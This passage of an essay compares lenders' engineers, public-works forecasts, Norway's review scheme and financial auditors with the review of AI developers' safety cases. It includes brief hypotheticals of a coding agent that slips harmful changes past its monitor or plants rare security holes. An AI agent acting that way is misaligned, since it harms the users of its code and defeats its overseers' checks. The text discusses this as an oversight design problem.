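Many lenders require their monitor to carry insurance against professional mistakes, which further weakens its incentive to be careful. A mistake may then cost the monitor little more than its excess, a higher premium the next year and some of its reputation. Without insurance, though, a small firm would go bankrupt before it had paid the lender much, so its duty of care would be worth little to the lender.

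### Who could stand where the lender stands

The lender's position is useful because the lender loses money if the reviewer is wrong and holds money that the borrower needs. An AI developer's shareholders are a poor substitute. A lender earns the agreed interest however well the project does, so it mostly worries about failure, while a shareholder also gains if a risky release succeeds. If a model harms the public, much of the loss falls on people who have no contract with the developer and no say in who reviews its safety case.

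A regulator could appoint the reviewer, receive the report and, if the law allowed it, forbid the release, which would give it more power than a bank. But its staff would lose no money if the reviewer missed something, and they would hear complaints about a delayed product immediately, while a missed danger might not show for years. Like the ministry's Nimrod team, the regulator could also fail to read the reports carefully, so it would need staff who could understand the review and were willing to act on it.

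A trust with power over a developer's board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, would be closer to the decision. It could choose the reviewer and insist on seeing the full report. Its trustees would have no money at risk either, and they would depend on the company for most of their information. Choosing directors is too slow a way to stop an imminent release, so the trust would need an explicit right to delay a release until the reviewer had reported.

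An insurer does lose money when things go wrong, which makes it the nearest financial match. It could refuse cover until its own engineer had examined the safety case. But its losses stop at the policy limit, so an insurer that covers a developer for up to £500 million loses no more in a £50 billion disaster than in a £500 million one. It also has little reason to care about harms that nobody can trace to a particular model, since they produce no claims. Unless the law or a customer requires insurance, a developer that dislikes the insurer's questions can go without cover. An insurer competing for a large client might also be as reluctant to ask those questions as Bank of Ireland was with Modus.

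Large customers have leverage because developers want their business. The bank in the coding agent example would suffer directly if a hidden security hole let thieves into its payment system. It could refuse to buy until a reviewer it chose had tested the monitor, and several banks could share the reviewer through reliance letters. But the bank would be checking its own use of the agent. It would have no particular reason to ask whether criminals could use the same model to attack a hospital, and it could not stop the developer from selling to others.

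Combining these roles might come closer. A law could require insurance before release and let the insurer appoint the reviewer, while the regulator kept the power to stop a release whose worst outcomes exceeded the policy limit. The public would still need some way to claim for harm, because otherwise the insurer would have little to lose. The legal duties of AI reviewers also remain unsettled.

### Releasing money and releasing models in stages

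The monthly certificate may be easier to adapt to AI than the lender's role. A developer could first use the coding agent on its own software, then sell it to ten customers, then to anyone. Before each expansion, a reviewer would check the evidence from the previous step and certify that it met conditions agreed in advance, such as the monitor having blocked a set share of harmful changes written by the agent. The developer could not expand without the certificate, just as a borrower cannot draw the next instalment of a loan without one.

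Davies describes a version without a lender. Charities and public bodies sometimes give grants for buildings. They expect no repayment, but they can still hire a monitor and pay in instalments, each dependent on a successful technical review. The funder cares whether the building serves its purpose, which is roughly how a regulator or a trust would see an AI release. Davies does not say how well these reviews work, and a grant funder still has the advantage of holding money the recipient wants.

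Stopping halfway is difficult in both fields. A lender that refuses the sixth instalment is left with a claim on a half-finished building, so it is tempted to keep paying. To stop, a developer with thousands of customers would have to take the agent away from them. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot take the model back, whereas a lender always keeps the money it has not yet paid out.

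Early stages can also look safer than they are. A construction monitor can see in month three that the steel is missing, but a rare failure in an AI model may appear only after heavy use. If the agent plants a serious security hole in one in every 100,000 sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of producing none. A full release with a million sessions would produce about ten.

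## Public works forecasts: promoters' figures and outside checks

In the Liverpool case, the lender's expert witness thought a competent monitor would have compared the borrower's total with an industry database of building costs. Researchers have made similar comparisons for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels around the world. The estimates mostly come from promoters, the public bodies or companies that propose a project and want permission and money to build it. A promoter's position is much like that of the team that writes an AI safety case, except that the actual cost of a project eventually becomes public.

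### Estimates and final costs for 258 projects

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and completed between 1927 and 1998. For each project, they compared the estimated construction cost at the time of the decision to build with the actual cost in the accounts at completion, after removing inflation. The actual cost was higher in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Overruns averaged 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

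The sample was not random, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues took every project for which they could get data, 343 in all, and dropped 85 with poor data. They suspect that the true average overrun is higher than 28%, because managers have a reason to withhold embarrassing figures. Swedish road projects whose costs came from the national auditor, where withholding was less of a problem, had larger overruns than the sample's roads as a whole.

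Promoters object that early estimates are bound to be rough and that projects change. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, acquired safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first estimate, so the final cost covered a better railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that people relied on the early estimate when they made the decision. They add that promoters often leave out safety or geological work at first because a cheaper project is easier to approve. The two sides can both be right about the same railway, but the early estimate is the right baseline for judging reviewers because they also have to report before the decision.

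### Optimism, lying or selection

The paper's most controversial conclusion, reached largely by elimination, is that lying best explains these overruns. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and become less common as forecasters gain experience, but neither happened. Optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants, would explain why the errors lean one way. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubted that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. That left strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval.

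Some direct evidence for this comes from interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning researcher. Many people who had worked on public transport forecasts told him they had had to "cook" the numbers to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for a project that a local politician wanted. But Wachs had a small sample and considered most of his evidence circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

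Their argument by elimination also overlooks selection. Suppose ten proposed tram lines would each cost £100 million, and honest estimators produce figures spread evenly from £80 million to £120 million. If the government funds the five with the lowest estimates, all five will run over budget, by about 13% on average, even though nobody lied and the ten errors cancel out. More experience would reduce these overruns only if it made the estimates more precise. A World Bank brief on traffic forecasts, PPIAF's *Delusion, Distortion, and Curses* (2016), lists two such selection effects alongside optimism and misrepresentation. In the "winner's curse", the bidder with the most inflated forecast tends to win the contract. In the "survivor's curse", the projects that get built tend to be the ones whose forecasts happened to err in their favour.

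Other critics reject the choice between error and lie. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) calls it a false dichotomy that does not fit how large projects come about. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the evidence for the optimism explanation also rests on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answered the first paper in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun*, which sets out five rules for studying cost overruns and accuses Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui of breaking all five. Flyvbjerg has since given optimism a larger role. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) treats optimism and misrepresentation as complementary explanations, with misrepresentation mattering more where political pressure is high.

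A reviewer can correct a low cost estimate without knowing why it is low, but the reason affects how the promoter responds. An honest optimist may accept the correction, while a promoter who understated the cost on purpose will look for a way around it.

### Toll-road forecasts for banks and for everyone else

Toll roads offer a rare chance to compare forecasts commissioned by people with different interests. Robert Bain and colleagues at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's studied forecasts of traffic, which determines a toll road's income. Their sample grew from 32 roads in 2002 to 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels by 2005. *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (Harvey, 2019), a review for the Australian government, reports that first-year traffic was on average 23% below forecast.

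The 2002 study separated forecasts commissioned by banks from those commissioned by others, such as public agencies and bidders, and gave each road a risk rating. *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects* (Lemp and Kockelman, 2009) reports the averages, shown here as actual first-year traffic as a percentage of forecast traffic.

| Risk rating of the road | Forecast commissioned by a bank | Forecast commissioned by others |
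|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 65% |
| High | 70% | 45% |

The banks' forecasts were closer to the truth in every row. One would expect this if forecasters lean towards their client's interest, since a bank loses money when traffic falls short and a bidder needs a high forecast to win. The gap is also widest for the riskiest roads, where a forecaster probably has the most room for judgement.

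However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of who commissions the forecast. Thirty-two roads spread over six cells leave about five in each, so one or two very bad results could account for much of the 45%. Standard & Poor's kept the formula for its risk rating secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two groups in each row were alike. Banks may also have been considering sounder roads, or ordering their forecasts later, when more was known. Some of the study's other results have not held up well. It showed average-risk roads climbing to 90% or 95% of forecast traffic within about five years, but when the team later followed 25 roads for five years, the average rose only from 77% to 79%.

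Lemp and Kockelman describe traffic forecasts for free roads as about as scattered as those for toll roads, but with much less bias towards predicting too much traffic. This may be because toll road promoters have to persuade investors to buy shares. It could also be because toll road forecasters have to predict how many drivers will refuse to pay.

The table is therefore suggestive evidence for letting the party at risk choose the forecaster, as lenders do with the independent engineer. It is also a reason not to expect too much from this, because the banks' own forecasts were still 10 to 30 points too high.

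### The Clem7 tunnel

Bain said that many traffic forecasts "resemble statements of advocacy rather than unbiased predictions", according to Streetsblog's *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014). One of the most expensive bad forecasts was for the Clem7 road tunnel in Brisbane. The construction company Leighton and the investment bank ABN Amro set up RiverCity Motorway to build and run the tunnel. New Matilda's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* (2016) reports that the engineering firm AECOM, whose Australian subsidiary was then called Maunsell, received A$2.7 million for the traffic modelling needed to persuade investors.

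AECOM forecast more than 60,000 vehicles a day within a month of opening. The document offering the investment to the public cited a forecast of about 100,000 a day after 18 months, according to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012). Traffic averaged 24,000 vehicles a day in the first six months after tolls began in April 2010. RiverCity went into receivership in February 2011. The tunnel had cost A$3 billion and later sold for A$618 million, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*.

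More than 1,000 small investors sued. AECOM and RiverCity settled with them for A$121 million without admitting liability, according to Local Transport Today's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016). The Federal Court of Australia (2016) approved the deal that August. AECOM had already settled with RiverCity's receivers in 2015. That payment was A$201 million, more than 70 times the modelling fee, according to ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit*, or $197 million according to Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015).

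Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the forecast was dishonest, careless or unlucky. The payments came about a decade after AECOM took on the work, and a penalty that distant may have little influence on someone preparing a forecast. AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia. Liability on this scale might make forecasters more careful, but it might also drive away firms with assets to lose and leave the work to firms with none.

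### Forecasting from past projects, and the Edinburgh tram

Correcting a forecast is cheaper before construction starts. The usual way to estimate a project's risks is to list everything that could go wrong and judge how likely and how costly each problem is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the inside view. It depends on the judgement of people close to the project, who can share the same optimism, and it leaves out problems nobody thought of. Reference class forecasting takes an outside view, in which forecasters look at how similar projects turned out before considering the details of their own.

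The Edinburgh tram is a good test case. In December 2007 the city council approved a line from the airport to Newhaven. The council's own company, tie, had estimated a base cost of £449 million. It added £49 million for risk and said there was a 90% chance that the total of £498 million would be enough.

The forecaster first collects similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest at least 20 to 30. The British Department for Transport's 2004 guidance, which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, used 46 rail projects. The forecaster then works out how large an allowance those projects would have needed. Adding 40% to the estimate would have covered the final cost of half the rail projects, 57% would have covered four in five, and 68% about nine in ten. Next, the forecaster adds the allowance that matches the risk the funder is willing to take. The forecaster may then adjust for differences in the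 new project, but only on hard evidence, because otherwise the optimism returns.

| Edinburgh tram, airport to Newhaven | Cost |
|---|---|
| tie's base estimate | £449 million |
| tie's estimate with its own risk allowance | £498 million |
| Base plus 40%, enough for half of past rail projects | £629 million |
| Base plus 57%, enough for four in five | £705 million |
| Base plus 68%, enough for about nine in ten | £754 million |
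| Cost the council reported in 2017, for a shorter line | £777 million |
| The public inquiry's best estimate, for the shorter line | £836 million |

The council had £545 million to spend, so even the 40% allowance would have shown that it probably could not afford the line. The tram opened almost three years late and stopped at York Place, well short of Newhaven. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* gives an expected cost of more than £1,043 million for the whole line.

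The last two rows of the table make the tram look more unusual than it was, because they include inflation and the percentages for past projects do not. The inquiry's figure also includes borrowing costs and compensation to businesses. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation, which is worse than the median of the 46 rail projects, but the 57% allowance would have covered it.

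The method was already known in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) dates its first practical use to 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed another of the city's proposed tram lines for a parliamentary committee. In 2005 the available funding was 54% above the base estimate. Older guidance called for an uplift of 44% for "standard" civil engineering and 66% for "non-standard", and the newer rail figure was 57%, so only the standard uplift fitted the budget. tie avoided the higher uplifts by classing the tram as standard, although the standard figure was based on three road projects. Its risk manager told the inquiry that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". tie then reduced the 44% to 24% on the grounds that it was managing its risks well, and by 2007 it had dropped the optimism allowance altogether.

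tie argued that its 90% risk figure was stricter than the official rule for projects at that late stage, which was to take the average expected risk and add 6% of the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this with tie's own numbers for the full two-phase network. The average expected risk was £38.6 million, and 6% of the total came to £34.0 million:

*£38.6 million + £34.0 million = £72.6 million*

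tie had allowed £51.6 million. Any reviewer who had the risk analysis could have done this sum before the council voted.

Outside reviewers reached different conclusions about the project. Arup questioned tie's reductions as early as 2004, and Transport Scotland, the government agency overseeing the grant, called a 12% risk allowance optimistic. tie kept its approach and wrote in the business case that Transport Scotland had agreed to it. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* found that statement misleading. A review team from the Office of Government Commerce called tie's risk monitoring "impressive" and endorsed the allowance. The team had assessed the process, which was sound, but the estimates used in it were optimistic guesses. The council approved the project even though other reviewers had found and reported the fault.

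An outside view is also of limited use for finding the cause of an overrun. The inquiry blamed this one mainly on tie's failure to finish the design and move underground pipes and cables before the main building work. The council could have used the record of 46 railways to predict an overrun of roughly this size, but someone still had to inspect the drawings and the streets to find out what would cause it.

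### Norway's finance ministry hires the reviewers

In Edinburgh, the promoter chose the comparison projects and decided which criticisms to accept. Norway gives promoters less freedom. Since 2000, large state projects have needed an outside review of their plan and cost estimate before parliament approves the budget. In 2005, the government added an earlier review, held before the cabinet chooses which kind of project to pursue. The rules now cover projects above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects, according to *The State Project Model for large investment projects*, a guide from the Concept research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

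The ministry or agency that wants the project prepares the documents, but Norway's Ministry of Finance hires the reviewers. The Concept programme's *The quality assurance scheme* lists seven groups of consultants that have a standing agreement with the Ministry of Finance. The ministry's contract notice, *Framework Agreement for the Quality Assurance of Concept Studies and Preliminary Projects* (2019), requires them to provide an independent analysis as well as check the promoter's documents. A consultant who hopes for another review has to satisfy the Ministry of Finance, which oversees the budget, and the road agency has no say in the choice. The arrangement resembles a lender's use of an independent engineer, except that the promoter cannot lawfully avoid the review by finding money elsewhere. However, under the Norwegian government's *The State Project Model*, two state transport companies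 arrange their own checks at the second stage.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found in an early evaluation that 80% of projects cost no more than the limit parliament had approved. Concept (2025) reports that costs averaged 4.8% below the approved budget. That budget includes a contingency, and a large enough contingency would keep any project within budget, so it is more informative to compare costs with the middle estimate, which a project should have an even chance of beating. Across 94 projects, costs averaged 4.4% above that estimate, and 41% of projects came in below it. Norway's estimates are still slightly optimistic, but far less so than those in Flyvbjerg's sample.

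It is harder to say how much of this is due to the outside reviewers. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, credit the combination of external review and better estimating methods, and Norway has no similar set of large projects without the review. The comparison with Flyvbjerg's 28% is also loose, because the countries, periods and types of project differ. Costs can also grow before the budget is set. The Concept programme's *The Norwegian governance scheme for major public investment projects* names rising estimates between the first review and the second as a remaining problem, and a road whose estimate doubled in that period could still finish on budget.

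### Scoring an AI developer's predictions

AI developers have no set of past cases comparable to the 46 finished railways. The abilities that worry the writers of safety cases are recent, and there have been too few AI disasters to calculate a rate. A developer could borrow a record from another technology, but it would be tempted to pick a flattering one, as tie did with its three roads. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) accepts that comparisons are hard to find for projects that use new technologies, but argues that such projects are especially likely to benefit from an outside view.

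A developer's own past predictions would make a more practical reference class. Safety cases contain claims that can be checked within months, such as how long a safeguard will hold out against attackers or how well the next model will do at hacking. Suppose the team behind the coding agent predicts that 2% of harmful changes will get past the monitor. The reviewer looks up thirty earlier predictions of this kind and finds that the true rate was at most twice the prediction in half of them, and at most five times the prediction in four out of five. The reviewer would then plan for 4%, or for 10% if the customer is a bank that wants to be safer. The reviewer would still need to examine the monitor test, but would have an estimate that does not depend on the team's confidence in it.

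Somebody would have to find the true rates, because a security hole that nobody notices looks the same as a success, whereas a railway's accounts show its final cost. The developer would need to let outsiders search a sample of the changes the monitor had approved. The reviewer, or a regulator, should also keep the list of predictions and finalize it before the results come in, because a developer that kept its own list could leave out the embarrassing ones. Developers who knew about the scoring might make claims too vague to score, such as that a safeguard is "robust". A reviewer could treat any such claim as unsupported until the developer put a number on it.

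Even a good forecasting record would cover only the kinds of failure that happen often enough to be counted. Thirty accurate predictions about blocked code changes would be a reason to trust the thirty-first, but weak evidence about whether the same model could help someone shut down a power grid.

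## Financial auditors paid by the companies they audit

A company listed on a stock exchange hires the outside accounting firm that audits it, unlike Norway's road agency, whose estimates are checked by people the finance ministry hires. Each year the auditor examines samples of the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it and can switch firms the following year. An assessor whom an AI developer chooses and pays is in much the same position, and auditing has a far longer record to study.

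### What an auditor loses by reporting a fault

The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor's staff have to learn how the business works. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, ‘low balling’, and disclosure regulation*, argued that firms competing for a new client will therefore bid less than the first audit costs them, which accountants call low balling, and recover the loss through later fees that exceed the cost of the work. The firm collects those fees only while it keeps the client, so an auditor who reports a fault risks losing them.

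Silence is also risky, because the fault may come out anyway. A purely self-interested auditor who has found a fault will report it only if silence would cost more:

*chance of exposure × penalty > chance of dismissal × value of future fees*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a client's future fees are worth $5 million to its auditor, and that there is a 40% chance the client will dismiss the auditor for reporting a fault. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the fault will come out later and cost the auditor $20 million in lawsuits and lost business.

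*Expected cost of reporting: 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million*

*Expected cost of silence: 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million*

This auditor keeps quiet. If the chance of exposure rises to 15%, silence has an expected cost of $3 million and the auditor reports the fault. Silence and reporting cost the same when the chance is 10%.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that a large audit firm depends less on any one client and has more to lose if its other clients leave after a scandal. A small firm with one dominant client depends heavily on that client and has little other business to protect. Specialist AI reviewers could easily end up in the same position, since only a few companies build the most advanced models.

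### Auditors who believe what they sign

The auditor in this calculation knows about the fault and decides what to do. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether an auditor's loyalties affect what the auditor believes before making any such decision.

In one experiment, 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) considered five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that a company had hired them to audit its accounts, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. None of them met a client or earned a fee from one, so reading who had hired them seems to have been enough to cause the difference.

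The result is only moderately strong. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. On the other hand, these auditors had reason to be wary of bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in a scandal, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

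The second experiment used 112 students and members of the public, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same file about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of eight professors had estimated. Sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' estimate.

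Some agents in this experiment earned a flat fee, some shared in the client's result, and some hoped the client would give them more business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, though with about 19 agents in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent earned a flat fee. Sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The agents may simply have wanted to be consistent with the advice they had already given. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but think working professionals would feel this pressure more strongly.

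If the bias is sincere, heavier penalties cannot do much about it. The bias makes auditors less likely to find faults, while penalties mostly affect whether they report the faults they find. An auditor who believes the accounts are sound does not think that signing them conceals anything, so the penalty for silence does not affect the decision. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. They add that punishment is distant and uncertain, while the client is close at hand. Penalties can still help indirectly, since a firm that fears lawsuits may have a second partner check each audit.

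The experiments also offer some support for adversarial review. The midpoint between the two sides' private valuations was $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third, very close to the professors' $14 million. Barrett and colleagues hoped that opposing biases would cancel out in this way when they compared the review of AI safety cases to a courtroom. An adversarial reviewer will probably come to believe the counter-case too firmly. But a decision-maker who reads both sides may still get close to the truth if both worked from the same evidence, as the agents in the experiments did.

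### Telling readers about the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest rather than remove it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 participants were students. Some of them, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and gave each estimator a suggested value. One group of advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimators guessed too high. The estimators learned of this incentive in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

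| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

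Disclosure made estimators somewhat more sceptical, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration in the advice. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect estimators to apply, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations further.

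The coin jars were an awkward test because nearly everyone undervalued them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain therefore describes a second study of 261 people that used the prices of real houses. Advisers whose pay rose with the estimate suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed this and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. The effect on people's earnings was similar to that in the first study.

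Other laboratory experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that the experiments in which it helped make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Audits also differ from advice about coins, because an auditor mostly chooses between signing and refusing to sign, which leaves less room to exaggerate. Moral licence could still matter, since an auditor who has published the fee may feel that readers can look after themselves. Similarly, a reader who is told that the developer paid for an AI assessment still doesn't know how much to discount its findings.

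### Do higher fees buy milder opinions?

If fees made auditors lenient, auditors should be most lenient with the clients that pay them most. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested this using going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the coming year. It found no significant link between these warnings and the fees a company paid its auditor for consulting and other non-audit work. It also found no significant link with audit fees or total fees.

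Two other studies have similar findings. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports no link between consulting fees and auditors' warnings among manufacturers in financial trouble, and more warnings for companies that paid higher audit fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that, among companies in possible distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning. It suggests that auditors are more careful with large clients to protect their reputations, since many people ask why the auditor gave no warning when a large client fails.

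These studies are good evidence against the simple view that auditors sell their opinions, but going-concern warnings are a fairly easy test. A company that is about to fail will not be paying fees for much longer, and its failure will bring attention to the audit. Both favour reporting under DeAngelo's condition. An auditor has more to gain by indulging a healthy-looking company that is quietly inflating its profits. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* also raises the possibility that the usual measures lack the statistical power to detect an effect. And if loyalty to the client made an auditor look less hard, it would find fewer problems, and no one could tell from its opinions that it had missed any.

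### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Enron, an American energy company, revealed that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed the errors. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

Investors could have looked those figures up. Cain recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, introduced a rule in 2000 requiring auditors' fees to be made public. Yet 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before the bankruptcy. Many analysts had conflicts of interest too, because their banks wanted business from the companies the analysts rated.

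In theory, concern for its reputation should have made Andersen speak up about Enron. The firm earned roughly $9 billion a year worldwide, and Enron supplied about 0.6% of that revenue. If Andersen was certain to lose Enron by speaking up, and certain to lose every client if its silence was exposed, then speaking up had the lower expected loss at any chance of exposure above 0.6%. Andersen did lose nearly everything. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and it had shut down as an audit firm long before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

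The Andersen partner who ran the Enron audit seems to have had different incentives from the firm. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, reports that Demetrios Logothetis, now the chief American audit regulator, said Andersen's technical experts had told the partner exactly what the accounting should be. The partner ignored them, he said, because the firm gave each partner the final word. On this account, Andersen found the fault but failed to report it. A partner whose standing depends on one very large client can lose most of that standing when the client leaves, while thousands of colleagues share the damage to the firm's name.

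Logothetis spent 40 years at a rival firm, and his diagnosis supports his own plans for inspecting auditors. *Does Size Matter?* also measured how important each client was to the local office, where the pressure to please clients should be strongest, and did not find that large clients received softer treatment. Enron shows that reputation can fail to discipline an auditor, but a single collapse can't show how often this happens.

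### The reforms of 2002

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act increased the criminal penalties for accounting fraud and changed auditors' incentives in four other ways. Each of these four changes affects a different part of DeAngelo's condition. The table applies each change separately to the earlier example, again with invented figures.

| Reform | Change in the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
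|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Ban on consulting | Future fees fall from $5 million to $2 million | $0.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Rotation | One year of fees remains, worth $1 million | $0.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Audit committee | Chance of dismissal falls from 40% to 10% | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Inspection | Chance of exposure rises from 5% to 15% | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |

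Every reform works here because the invented changes are large enough. Real changes are much harder to measure. The Act applied to the whole country at about the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison, unlike in the randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat.

**Consulting.** The Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. This was a large change, because by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. The studies of going-concern warnings give little reason to think the ban made opinions more honest, so its defenders have to rely more on Enron and on the experiments with sellers' and buyers' agents. A possible drawback is that a firm that advises a company may learn things that help it audit the accounts. The ban also doesn't restrict the audit fee, which was almost half of what Enron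 paid its auditor.

The lead partner on an audit must step down after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. EY has audited Coca-Cola for about a century, according to Logothetis. The European Union, however, generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years. A firm in its last year has no future fees from the client to protect, so it may be more likely to report a fault. But its replacement has to learn the business from scratch, and may be less likely to find one.

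Andersen's collapse forced all its clients to change firms at once, which makes it the closest American equivalent to compulsory rotation, but some clients followed their old audit team to its new employer. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, found that companies with greater agency concerns (more reason to worry that managers' interests differ from shareholders') were more likely to leave their old team. A simple comparison of companies that left with those that stayed would therefore mix the effect of a new auditor with differences that already existed between the companies.

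An audit committee, made up of directors from outside management, now has the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor. The 29% and 21% approval rates suggest that it matters whom auditors think they are working for. But the committee is still part of the company, and its members may dread having to announce that profits were false as much as the managers do. Auditors also still deal with the managers every day. There is little direct evidence that this reform works, though a committee can at least demand information that the public cannot get.

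The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks auditors' work. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. According to Logothetis, who now chairs it, inspectors pick about 55 audits out of thousands, partly by risk and partly at random.

Choosing audits for inspection purely at random would not deter auditors much. If a firm had 2,000 audits, each would have less than a 3% chance of inspection. Added to the 5% chance of exposure in the example, that is still below the 10% at which the auditor starts to report. Choosing by risk gives inspectors a better chance of reaching the audits that matter, but it also lets firms guess which ones will be inspected. Logothetis said that firms "send an army of people out there" to check the files of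 clients the inspectors might choose. This presumably improves those audits, but it also makes the inspected sample look better than the rest.

### American inspections in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 the PCAOB published improved inspection results for the Big Four. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. A serious deficiency means the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, though the opinion may still have been correct.

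The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, treats the decline as a sign of meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is more sceptical. It calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate between 14% and 17%. By its estimate, chance would produce such a large fall between 2024 and 2025 only about once in 14,000 times, so either the audits improved very quickly or the inspections changed.

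The commentary offers the PCAOB's recent troubles as a possible explanation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms see drafts of their inspection reports and can ask the board to remove findings, and the law keeps these exchanges secret. All four reports carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. This might mean that some firms had challenged their findings, though the author admits that this is speculation. The drafts would be the most helpful evidence of whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become more lenient, but they are not public. The commentary suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for them.

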